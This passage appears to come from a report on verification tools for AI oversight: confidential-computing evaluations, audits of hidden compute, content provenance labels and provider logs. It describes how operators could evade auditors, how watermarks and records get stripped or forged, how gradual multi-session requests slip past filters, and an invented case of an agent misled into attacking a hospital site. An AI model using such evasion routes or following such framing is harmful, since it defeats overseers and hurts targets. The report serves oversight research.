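Google took that risk in a second pilot, announced in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Two outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, on an H100 and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from MLCommons that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

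The plan had to protect secrets in the code as well as in the weights and prompts. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. In practice, Gemini depended on some proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

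Google also had more control than the design intends. A TEE is meant to protect the user unless the host and the chip maker collude. In this pilot, Google owned the model, hosted the TEE and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the TEE's operating system to confirm its hash, because Google's private signing keys go into each build. The evaluators had better protection than a promise not to log their prompts, but they still had to trust Google a lot.

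An overseer could also compare the hash of the weights it tested with the hash of the weights the developer serves to the public. This would show whether the developer had submitted a safer model than the one it sells. Gloria Z warns that the hashing method needs care, because a badly specified one could give two very different models the same hash.

Commercial demand supported the chips and cloud services used in the pilots, but the evaluation software needed other funding. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, with supporting the software's development from early prototypes to the Google pilot. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Meta gave early funding. The market for a tool that lets outsiders test a secret model with secret questions seems to be small.

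The technology also does not give an evaluator the right to test anything. In September 2026, two years after the first pilot, Anthropic reportedly declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK institute for testing before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Even during a test, the party that launched the TEE can turn it off.

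### What a second virtual machine could hide

An attestation from a confidential virtual machine covers only that machine. The same server can run another one beside it, and the isolation provided by the trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents either from detecting what the other does. An operator could give an auditor a valid attestation from the first machine while the second trains a forbidden model. WhatsApp's users have no reason to worry about this, because their messages go to the attested machine.

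The operator would not have to hide much. In Gloria Z's example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, 1% of the computing was enough to reach the proposed treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ operations in under four months. The time depends heavily on the hidden share:

| Hidden share | Equivalent number of GPUs | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 days |
| 1% | 100 | 116 days |
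| 0.32% | 32 | About 1 year |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 years |

These times are for GPUs that always run at full speed, which training doesn't achieve. At 40% of full speed, the hidden 1% would take about 290 days to finish the run. To rule out a run of this size being finished within a year, an auditor would still have to account for about 99.2% of the data centre's capacity.

Attestation alone can't do that, so Gloria Z suggests several other checks. Meters could compare the building's power use and network traffic with the work the operator declares. An auditor could also have a GPU run a quick calculation on the weights it supposedly holds in memory. If the weights weren't there, the GPU would have to fetch them and would return the result too late.

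An auditor can also repeat a random sample of the declared jobs. Say the operator hides 1% of its computing by inventing one in every 100 jobs. An auditor who repeats 300 jobs has about a 95% chance of picking at least one fake, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The operator could instead overstate the computing used in every job by 1%. To notice that, the auditor would have to measure each job's use with an error of less than 1%.

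An auditor could check the declared work against a GPU's counters, which record the activity of its parts in detail. But detailed counts can reveal something about the data, so the GPU blocks outside access to them in confidential mode. Meta still collects coarser readings, such as overall utilisation and power draw, which would help but probably not enough to find a missing 1%.

Gloria Z lists this accounting problem as one of the few without a settled solution, and doubts that it is easy to solve even for a data centre that inspectors already know about. Customers are unlikely to pay for a solution, because knowing what the neighbouring machines do doesn't make a private chat service any better.

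### Faults that customers pay to fix

Gloria Z is more optimistic about weaknesses that also hurt the commercial product, because companies have a reason to repair them. WhatsApp's experience supports this view. Before WhatsApp launched Private Processing, the security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing it and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity (Trail of Bits, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025).

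Some of the faults could have let a compromised system pass attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes three kinds:

- The system loaded some settings after it had taken its measurements, so a dishonest insider could have used them to run extra code without changing the hash.
- The app accepted the security patch level that the firmware reported, without checking it against AMD's signed certificate.
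- The attestation didn't include a random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have reused its report indefinitely.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partially fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor. Trail of Bits blamed the implementation rather than the basic idea, but expects other companies' systems to have similar flaws.

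An auditor who relied on the same attestation would have been exposed to the same faults and benefited from the repairs without paying for them. The NCC Group, another security firm, spent 115 person-days on a separate review of the summary feature. Few regulators could easily afford that much expert work for every system they oversee.

Customers are also likely to pay for protection of larger models, since the leading models don't fit on one GPU. When Gu and colleagues studied the H100 in 2025, NVIDIA had disabled confidential mode for workloads spanning several GPUs. Meta's white paper now allows for models that run on several GPUs, but warns that this generation of chips doesn't encrypt the fast links between them. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt those links. An overseer needs the same improvement, because the models that worry governments most usually don't fit on a single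 GPU.

Commercial demand is less certain to produce reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code, get exactly the same program, and so confirm what a hash stands for. Meta has an interest in them because it wants outside researchers to vouch for WhatsApp, but Trail of Bits found that its builds weren't yet fully reproducible. Many customers would probably settle for a well-known auditor's word. Companies also have a reason not to publish all their code, because the code that runs a model efficiently can be a trade secret.

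### Faults that matter mainly to an overseer

Every attestation ultimately depends on keys held by AMD, Intel or NVIDIA. Meta treats collusion with its chip suppliers as out of scope, which is sensible for a messaging service because AMD has little to gain from reading users' messages. Verifying a treaty between the United States and China would be harder, because all three companies are American and Chinese inspectors would have to trust firms that the US government could pressure. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable to rely only on vendors from one country, and calls the vendors' control of these keys the biggest open question. One proposal is to require signatures from several parties, and another is to derive each chip's identity from tiny physical irregularities, so that no manufacturer has to assign a secret key.

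The chips' firmware is mostly secret too. In NVIDIA's system, Gu and colleagues could read the source code of only one component, the driver that connects the operating system to the GPU. Trask and colleagues reasonably defend closed firmware in CPUs on the grounds that every customer gets the same version, so a cloud company can't target one customer with a special version. But this would reassure a treaty inspector less, because a government that knew of a secret weakness in every chip could exploit it anywhere.

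Physical access is another problem. NVIDIA assumes that an attacker may control the server remotely or tap the cable between the CPU and the GPU. But it considers opening the chip package and reading the connections inside impractical, so it doesn't encrypt the GPU's memory. In a commercial data centre, locks and cameras also keep most people away from the machines, but under a treaty, the party under suspicion would control those locks and cameras. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around TEE protections, including some that require physical access.

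Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little from defending against such powerful opponents. Governments may therefore have to pay for these defences themselves. The UK government has asked specialists in confidential computing and verification, among others, for information on *Secure AI infrastructure*. Projects such as OpenTitan publish designs for security chips that anyone can inspect, and some Chromebooks already contain chips with open designs. Making a whole GPU open to inspection would take much longer.

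Existing products are therefore more useful to a national regulator than to a treaty inspector. A regulator could reasonably trust AMD and NVIDIA about as much as WhatsApp's users do, and could threaten to prosecute a company that tampered with its chips. The regulator would still need another way to detect computing work done outside the attested machines.

### When nobody at the provider can see misuse

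TEEs can also make oversight harder, because they can stop an AI provider from reading its users' conversations. An ordinary provider scans conversations for signs of misuse, has staff review the worst, and sometimes contacts the police. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis et al., 2026) says that a provider that "cannot read" conversations also "cannot moderate" them.

Incognito Chat, which Meta announced in May 2026, extends Private Processing from summaries and writing help to whole conversations with Meta's chatbot. Meta runs safety filters inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), and these can refuse a request or temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get around them. But nobody at Meta sees the request, the filter's decision or the refusal.

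The filters may handle a single dangerous question about as well as they would elsewhere, but they are less suited to a project that someone spreads over many harmless-looking sessions. Christakis and colleagues note that filters already struggle when a user builds up to a harmful request gradually. Private Processing makes this worse because it keeps nothing after a session, so neither the filters nor Meta's staff can later link the sessions.

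Even statistics on the filters' decisions are hard to get, because Meta designed the system so that its staff can't infer those decisions from the amount of data passing between components. This protects users, but Meta may not know whether refusals doubled last week. An overseer could ask Meta to add a daily total of refusals. The TEE already exports some approved log messages and counters, and a total across many users would reveal little about any one of them.

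A company may have commercial reasons not to ask for that total. Christakis and colleagues point out that recent lawsuits against chatbot makers depend on what the company knew or should have known about dangerous conversations. A company that can't read those conversations may be harder to hold liable. This could make private AI attractive to the company's lawyers as well as its users, and discourage it from collecting even anonymous warnings.

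Some people at OpenAI think better designs can avoid the conflict. In the OpenAI conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation can support safety checks as well as privacy. OpenAI's head of security has described a plan for automated systems to detect problems and pass only the most serious, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, which quotes the plan, raises the question of whether the detection would run on the user's device or in a TEE. Gloria Z suggests passing flagged conversations to a second private system that decides what to do.

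These designs make a deliberate exception to the privacy protection, so users would have to trust whoever decides what counts as serious. Attestation could help here too. If the rules for passing on a conversation are part of the measured program, an outsider can check that the company hasn't quietly widened them.

### What the major providers offer

Meta's Incognito Chat is the clearest example of a private chatbot from a large AI company. However, on August 19, 2026, its launch page still described it as rolling out over the coming months, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, uses Apple's servers to handle requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Apple says it can't see their contents.

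Google has published a similar design for private AI, which uses Google's own AI chips as well as GPUs. It also rents TEEs with H100s to cloud customers, as it did in the pilot with AVERI. Microsoft rents similar machines, one of which hosted the 2024 pilot. Customers of these cloud services decide which program to run and who can check it.

OpenAI has moved more gradually. In August 2025 it was considering encryption for temporary chats, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). Axios pointed out that OpenAI is itself one end of the conversation, so encrypting messages in transit doesn't stop the company from reading them. During a later court fight over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI said its long-term plans included encryption that would prevent even the company from accessing conversations, as quoted in *private ai clouds are the future of inference*.

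OpenAI now offers Private Safety Processing to eligible business customers who connect to its models through their own software. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* describes it as giving them stronger assurances about how OpenAI retains prompts and answers. That promise is narrower than Meta's, because a company can limit what it stores and still read conversations as they happen.

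Anthropic has also published material on running models in TEEs. But in May 2026 Christakis and colleagues still considered it an open question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would run their main chatbots in TEEs. An overseer who relied on attestation alone would therefore miss a lot of ordinary AI use.

The gap is even larger for training. The private AI services attest to the machines that answer users' questions, because users want proof of what happens to their data. A company that trains its own model in its own data centre has no customer asking for proof of what the chips are doing.

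## Content provenance standards used to label AI-generated media

Evidence of a picture's origin has to be in the file or somewhere the viewer can look it up, because someone who finds the picture on social media can't get an attestation from the chip that made it. Content Credentials are signed records, attached to a media file, that state how it was made and edited. An overseer could use them to tell which pictures came from AI and which company's system produced them. They follow a standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group of technology and media companies that writes it.

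### Who wanted the records

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, started the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019. Microsoft and the BBC led a similar effort called Project Origin, and in 2021 the two groups formed C2PA to write a single standard. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, gives this history and some of the reasons for using the records. The members wanted different things from them:

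- Photographers and artists wanted credit for their work. They can now also add a "do not train" tag, which asks AI developers not to train on it.
- Camera makers got a feature to offer professionals. Leica and Nikon began adding support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*.
- News organisations wanted audiences to be able to recognise their real footage. A fake is harder to pass off as the work of a broadcaster that signs everything it publishes.
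- Brands wanted to protect their copyright and reputation. Adobe sells them a product for this, and the advertising group Publicis sits on C2PA's steering committee.
- AI companies wanted to be able to check whether their own model had made a picture that was in the news, as Andy Parsons of Adobe told Digiday in 2024. Marked pictures are also easier to keep out of the training data for later models, which can get worse if they learn from AI output.

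The AI companies joined late. Google, Meta and OpenAI all announced support within one week in February 2024, according to Information Age's *Big tech rallies around AI labelling standard*. At the time, critics were warning about deepfakes in that year's elections, and the EU was finishing a law requiring AI companies to mark their output. Technology companies also signed an election pledge, AI Elections Accord's *The Commitments*, which gave C2PA records as an example of what they might develop.

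*The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, says that regulation sped up adoption but did not create the project. The dates support this claim better for signed photographs, which camera makers offered before most people had heard of generative AI, than for AI labels.

PetaPixel complained in 2025 that the initiative had drifted from its original aim of proving that photographs are real. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, for example, added a record only to pictures edited with AI. Camera makers were waiting for newspapers to use the records, while newspapers were waiting for more cameras to produce them.

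### How a Content Credential works

Say a photojournalist photographs a flood with a camera that supports the standard. C2PA (2025) describes the parts of the record that the camera would attach, and how a viewer checks them:

1. **Assertions.** The camera writes statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time. The standard defines 20 types of assertion and allows companies to add their own. Every record must include a list of actions, in this case "created", and a hard binding.
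2. **Hard binding.** The camera hashes the image data and stores the hash as an assertion. If anyone changes even one pixel, the hash no longer matches.
3. **Claim.** The camera puts together a list of the assertions and connects it to the signer.
4. **Signature.** The camera signs the claim with its private key and adds the certificate for that key. It can also obtain a timestamp from a trusted authority, either immediately or later. Without a timestamp, the record becomes invalid when the certificate expires.
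5. **Check.** The viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and follows the certificate to an issuer on the C2PA Trust List.

The trust list is necessary because anyone can create their own certificate and sign a picture with it. Issuers on the list must follow C2PA's rules. Companies that make signing products must show how well they protect their keys, and the certificate states the security level they reached.

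If the newspaper's picture editor crops the photograph, the hard binding breaks, so the editing software creates a second record with a new hash, the action "edited" and a new signature. The software checks the camera's record, notes the result and includes that record as the "parent" of the new one. If the editor pastes in an AI-generated sky, the software adds the sky's record as a "component". A reader can then trace the published picture back to the camera and the AI tool.

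Editing a file in software without C2PA support breaks its chain of provenance records. Someone can add a new record afterwards, but readers must then rely solely on that signer's account of what happened earlier.

A valid record shows who signed the statements and that nobody has altered them since. C2PA says it does not judge whether they are true. For example, a forger could make a picture of a flood with AI, display it on a good screen and photograph the screen with a camera that signs its photos. The record would correctly state that the camera took the photo, even though the flood never happened.

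### How an AI image loses its record

*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a March 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, helps explain what can happen to the provenance record of a picture made with ChatGPT and posted to Instagram. So does a commentary on the audit by the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC (2026).

1. **Generation.** OpenAI attaches a signed C2PA record that identifies the picture as AI-generated. Google does too, but uses a different version of the standard. Meta's AI tool adds only an ordinary metadata tag defined by IPTC, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.
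2. **Saving.** If the user downloads the original file, the record comes with it. A screenshot is a new file without the record.
3. **Upload.** Social media platforms often resize and compress pictures. This changes the image data, so the hash no longer matches, and many platforms remove the record altogether. A platform could instead read the record first and sign a new one that declares the resizing.
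4. **Reading.** Instagram appears to look for the IPTC tag but not for C2PA records, so it would miss this one even if the file arrived intact.
5. **Display.** Some platforms read the records only for internal purposes and don't show users a label, as Parsons told Indicator in October 2025.
6. **Resharing.** A friend saves the picture from Instagram and posts it to LinkedIn. LinkedIn does read C2PA records, but if Instagram has removed this one, there is nothing left to read.

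Nobody in this example tried to hide anything. Someone who did want to remove the record would need only a screenshot.

### Finding a lost record with a watermark or fingerprint

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online repository and let viewers find it from the picture alone. It calls a record backed up this way a Durable Content Credential.

An invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes that software can detect, can link a picture to its provenance record. The pattern encodes an identifier, say 83114. If Instagram removes the record from the file, a viewer's software can still read the number from the compressed picture and retrieve record 83114 from a repository.

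Another way is to use a fingerprint, which software calculates from the picture without changing it. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint should stay nearly the same when the picture changes slightly. A very simple one divides a picture into four squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each that is darker. Squares with brightness 200, 50, 120 and 30 average 100, so the fingerprint is 1010. After compression, the values might be 196, 55, 118 and 33, which average 100.5 and give the same fingerprint.

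Many unrelated pictures would also produce the fingerprint 1010. Real fingerprints are much longer, but they can still match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results. A watermark identifies a picture with more certainty, but somebody has to add it before the picture spreads.

Both methods require someone to run the repository, and the viewer's software has to find it. C2PA doesn't run a central repository, and in September 2025 its members were still discussing how software should find the right one.

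Watermarks can also show, without a repository, that a particular company's AI made a picture. Google's SynthID is the best-known example. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), the company says it has been working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI on transparency across platforms.

A watermark should survive a screenshot, but it may not survive a deliberate attack, such as having another AI model redraw the picture. An attacker might also copy a watermark from an AI image onto a real photograph. A politician caught in an embarrassing photograph could then point to the watermark as proof that the photograph was fake.

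### How often the records and labels appear

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that, as of July 1, 2026, IPTC's software had found C2PA records in 15 of the 6,845 images it had fetched from websites, or 0.22%. That was up from four images, or 0.09%, on May 19.

The 15 images included four from IPTC's website. Most of the others came from news sites in countries such as Kyrgyzstan, Chad and Japan. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any of them, although a record signed by Adobe's software could contain an earlier one from a camera. Thirteen records were valid. One had an expired certificate, and another had a hash that no longer matched the image, which typically happens when a website's delivery network recompresses the file.

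The crawl suggests that readers of these sites would almost never find a record. It can't show how many images had a record before publication or how many have a watermark. It also doesn't cover social media or estimate how many of the images came from AI. Even if the sample were random, 15 finds would be consistent with a true share of about 0.12% to 0.36%.

In a March 2026 audit, Indicator tested whether five platforms that had promised to label AI content did so when the content should have been easy to recognise. A reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the platforms. The table combines Indicator's results with IPTC's explanation of what each platform missed.

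| Platform | Share labelled | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Content from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Content from Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Content from Meta, among others |
| TikTok | About a third | Content from Meta, among others |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Apparently anything marked only with C2PA |

LinkedIn and Pinterest may have reached the same score because each could read the marks of two of the three companies. LinkedIn read C2PA but not the IPTC tag. Pinterest read both, but couldn't interpret Google's more complex C2PA records. IPTC therefore advises AI companies to add both kinds of mark.

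The results were better than in Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, when the platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

These figures probably overstate how well platforms label AI content in general, because the reporter used tools from three large companies and didn't try to hide that the content was AI-generated. The audit also doesn't measure what share of a platform's AI content is labelled. It does show that much of the problem lies with the platforms, since they all received the same kinds of files and some labelled more than four times as many as others.

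### What the EU and California now require

Two laws now require AI companies to do some of what C2PA's members had left optional. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, for new systems. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, 2026, after the legislature delayed it by seven months.

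The table compares the two laws. The information on EU fines comes from Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), and the details of California's law come from TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark content | Providers of generative AI systems in the EU | Providers with more than 1 million monthly users |
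| Type of content | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| Next date | February 2, 2027: companies that signed the code connect their detectors | January 1, 2027: duties for large platforms |

California's penalty looks small compared with the EU's. A company that lacked the required detection tool for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day.

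The EU law says little about how to mark content, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code to fill in the details, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). Companies that sign it agree to the following, among other things:

- They mark most images, video and audio twice, with signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither.
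- They offer a free detector for their own systems' output. Regulators, police, journalists and researchers can use it as much as they like.
- They let users download the detector's result as a signed file, with a hash of the content and the time of the check.
- If they shut down a detector they built and don't replace it, they hand it to the authorities, who can then still check old content.

Neither law names C2PA, but according to IPTC (2026) it is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata. The EU can therefore rely on a standard that the industry already built. The free detectors and the handover rule help an overseer in ways that few paying customers would have asked for.

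By November 18, 2026, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the part of the code for AI providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The list doesn't include Midjourney, Adobe or xAI, which develops Grok, but the law applies to their generators in the EU whether or not they sign.

Companies were slow to provide the detectors. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for them at 13 companies that appeared to have enough users to fall under California's law. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own AI tool. Some companies may have added or improved detectors since then.

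Anyone checking an unfamiliar picture also has to guess which company's detector to try. To address this, the code requires signatories to connect their detectors by February 2027 or add a public signpost to the content that would tell viewers which detector to use.

The code requires companies to test their marks against compression, cropping and deliberate attacks. There are no agreed benchmarks yet, so for now companies can use their own, and the authorities can review the results.

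### AI content from people who don't cooperate

C2PA designed its standard for voluntary use by people who want to prove where their work came from. This makes it less useful to an overseer looking for deceptive AI content, because the people who make such content would rather not reveal its origin. The laws reduce this problem by requiring the company that makes the generator to mark its output, so an ordinary user's picture is marked even if the user didn't choose it.

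Provenance standards don't help much when someone runs an open model on their own computer and removes the code that adds the marks. Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute made a similar criticism of the 2024 election pledge in Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation*. Under the EU code, developers of open-source models only have to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata. Software that looks for traces of AI in unmarked pictures might catch some of these cases, but Bontcheva and colleagues considered it too immature to meet the law's requirements.

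A hypothetical platform has 1,000 pictures, of which 300 are AI-generated. Tools that mark their output made 240 of these, and tools that don't made the other 60. If the platform labels two thirds of the marked pictures, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did in Indicator's audit, 160 get labels. A viewer would then see 840 unlabeled pictures, of which 140, or one in six, are AI-generated. Even if the platform labeled every marked picture, the 60 unmarked AI pictures would still go unlabeled, and they are probably the ones most likely to deceive people.

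PetaPixel proposes verifying real photographs instead of detecting AI-generated ones. If every real photograph had a provenance record, viewers could distrust any picture without one. This would also work against people who don't cooperate, since they couldn't easily produce a trusted signature. But at the rate IPTC found, more than 99% of the pictures on news sites have no such record, so viewers would have to distrust them too.

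The NSA and its partners advise against treating a missing provenance record as a bad sign, because people can have good reasons to leave one out, including privacy. They also warn that the public may start to do so as the records become common.

For now, the marks are more useful for supervising AI companies than for catching people who use AI-generated media to deceive. A regulator can generate a few hundred pictures with a company's tool, check them for marks and run them through the company's detector. Indicator did roughly this with a very small staff.

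### The privacy objection

A record that proves where a photograph came from can also reveal who took it and where, which could endanger someone who films police violence or photographs a war. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that the records can include precise locations and details about the creator, and that companies can connect them to commercial and government identity systems. C2PA's own study of possible harms acknowledges that its tools "may result in human rights violations" and that governments might misuse them.

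C2PA answers that creators choose whether to use the records and what to include, and that they can remove some sensitive details later. It has also moved statements about people's identity out of the core standard into a separate specification. The World Privacy Forum acknowledges these safeguards but doubts they are enough. Some types of information can't be removed, removed details may still be accessible elsewhere, and a company that builds a product on C2PA can ignore the privacy guidance. Creators are also less free to opt out if people distrust pictures that have no record.

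The new laws partly address privacy. California's detection tools must not reveal personal information from a picture's record. The EU code tells companies to keep private details out of the AI mark unless they are necessary or the user asks for them, and to delete pictures submitted to a detector as soon as the check is finished. WITNESS (2026) asked the experts drafting the code to let companies remove personal information from existing records at the person's request or when the record doesn't need it. The final rule on preserving metadata has an exception for legitimate processing but does not explicitly permit such removal.

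Marks on AI-generated media need less personal information than provenance records for photographs do. A mark can tell a viewer that a picture came from Google's system without identifying the user who asked for it. Cameras raise harder privacy questions, and California's law will extend to them in 2028. Senator Josh Becker, the law's sponsor, says in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that qualifying devices will then begin adding information about when, where and how people made their recordings.

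## Billing records, abuse logs and customer identity used to trace misuse

A watermark can show that a picture came from Google's AI, but not who asked for it or what else that person was doing. To find that out, an investigator needs the provider's customer records. AI providers keep many of these, for reasons ranging from billing to catching hackers, but they usually delete the most revealing ones first.

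### Four records that are easy to confuse

People call all of the following "logs", but they have different readers and last for different lengths of time.

- Token counts are the basis of the bill. Besides input and output, the large providers separately count the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, as Ansari notes.
- Abuse-monitoring logs hold the prompts and outputs themselves, which the provider keeps for a while to look for misuse. OpenAI's can also include the scores of classifiers, programs that check text for signs of harm.
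- Audit logs are a feature for business customers, whose security staff want to know which employee or program did what. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* describes them as answering "Who did what, where, and when?"
- Identity data include names, payment cards and internet addresses. Besides stopping fraud, they help providers to keep out customers under sanctions and to catch rivals who copy a model by training their own on its answers.

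| Record | Who reads it | How long it lasts | Can the customer turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | The provider's billing staff and the customer's finance department | Usually years for the invoice, because of tax rules | No |
| Abuse-monitoring logs | Classifiers, and sometimes a few of the provider's reviewers | Usually 30 days, or longer if flagged | Some business customers can, with approval |
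| Audit logs | The customer's security staff | Often as long as the customer chooses | Partly, and the most detailed ones are often off at first |
| Identity data | The provider's fraud and compliance staff | Usually at least as long as the account exists | No, but the customer can lie |

A customer who pays for zero data retention removes only the abuse logs. OpenAI's *Your data* puts billing information, usage statistics and account details in a separate category, "system data", which contains no customer content. An investigator could still use these records to learn who used the model, when and how much.

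Audit logs depend more on the customer's choices. Amazon's Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several developers, can save every full request and response to the customer's own storage, but this is off by default, according to AWS's *Model invocation logging*. A separate log records who called the service, but it includes some types of event only if the customer configures them, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. Google always records administrative changes, such as a new user's permissions, and keeps those records for 400 days, but customers have to enable most records of who read or used data. At OpenAI, an account owner has to switch on the audit log, and nobody can switch it off afterward.

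Identity checks have become stricter for the strongest models. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government ID before they could use some of its models, and let each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are majority-owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, such as China. Its privacy policy also allows it to collect ID documents and biometric data in certain circumstances, as Ansari notes.

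### How long providers keep prompts and outputs

The rules for abuse-monitoring logs differ by provider and model. The table shows the rules for business customers who connect their own software to a model.

| Provider | Most models | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 days, or none for approved customers | The same, but OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers |
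| Anthropic | Depends on the contract, which can provide for none | At least 30 days by default for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors |
| Google, for its own models | Up to 90 days for prompts that look suspicious | Up to 30 days for a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work |
| Google, for other companies' models | Depends on the model | Up to 30 days for everything sent to or from Claude Fable and Mythos, or GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna |
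| Amazon | None for many models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | Up to 30 days for Claude Fable |

Companies can keep flagged material much longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data* gives a limit of two years for conversations its classifiers flag as breaking the rules, and seven years for the classifiers' scores. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them, and some features, such as stored conversations, keep data until the customer deletes it.

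Large customers often get less scrutiny than small ones. By default, Google exempts companies that have negotiated a master agreement with it from its 90-day logging of suspicious prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Other customers have to take several separate steps to reach zero retention, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

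An overseer also can't count on these rules staying the same. Google's stricter logging for the most capable outside models lasted 60 days when Ansari saved the company's rules in May 2026, and now lasts 30. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon's customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and have people review them. AWS's *Data retention* now states that Amazon keeps the data, which its own staff may review, and doesn't share them with Anthropic.

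The change protects customers but leaves the evidence spread across several companies. An investigator who wants records of everything a suspect did with Claude Fable may have to ask Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### One agent session in all four records

Suppose a hospital finds that somebody attacked its appointment website in the early hours of October 6. The attack came from an AI agent running on the account of a small web design firm. The agent worked from 2:10 to 3:40 a.m. and sent 180 requests to a model. (The firm, the hospital and the numbers are invented.)

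The bill shows 9 million input tokens at $3 a million ($27) and 400,000 output tokens at $15 a million ($6), totaling $33. Each request averaged 50,000 tokens in and about 2,200 out. A person typing questions would rarely send so much text, but an agent often does, because it sends its growing history back to the model at every step. The investigator can infer that an agent was probably running while the staff were asleep. But an agent repairing a client's website overnight could produce an identical bill, because the charges depend on the number of tokens, not their content.

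The text in the abuse-monitoring log shows that someone told the agent the hospital had hired the firm to test its security, and that the agent then tried to get past the login page. The log also includes the website's replies, because the agent passed them to the model. It doesn't show whether the hospital had hired the firm, so the investigator has to ask the hospital.

The audit log shows that someone signed in as the firm's manager at 1:52 a.m., from an internet address the firm had never used, and created a new access key. The agent used that key for all 180 requests.

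The identity data are the firm's name, its payment card and a copy of the manager's passport. On their own they make the manager the obvious suspect, but together with the audit log they suggest that someone stole the manager's password. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials.

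If the hospital doesn't notice the attack until November 17, the provider will have deleted the text around November 5, unless a classifier flagged the session. The investigator can still find the bill, the new key and the passport, but the provider has no evidence left of what the agent did. With zero retention, the text would have been gone by early morning on October 6.

### What providers have found in their own records

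Providers search these records themselves and publish some of what they find. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, then spent ten days tracing the accounts, banning them and warning the targets.

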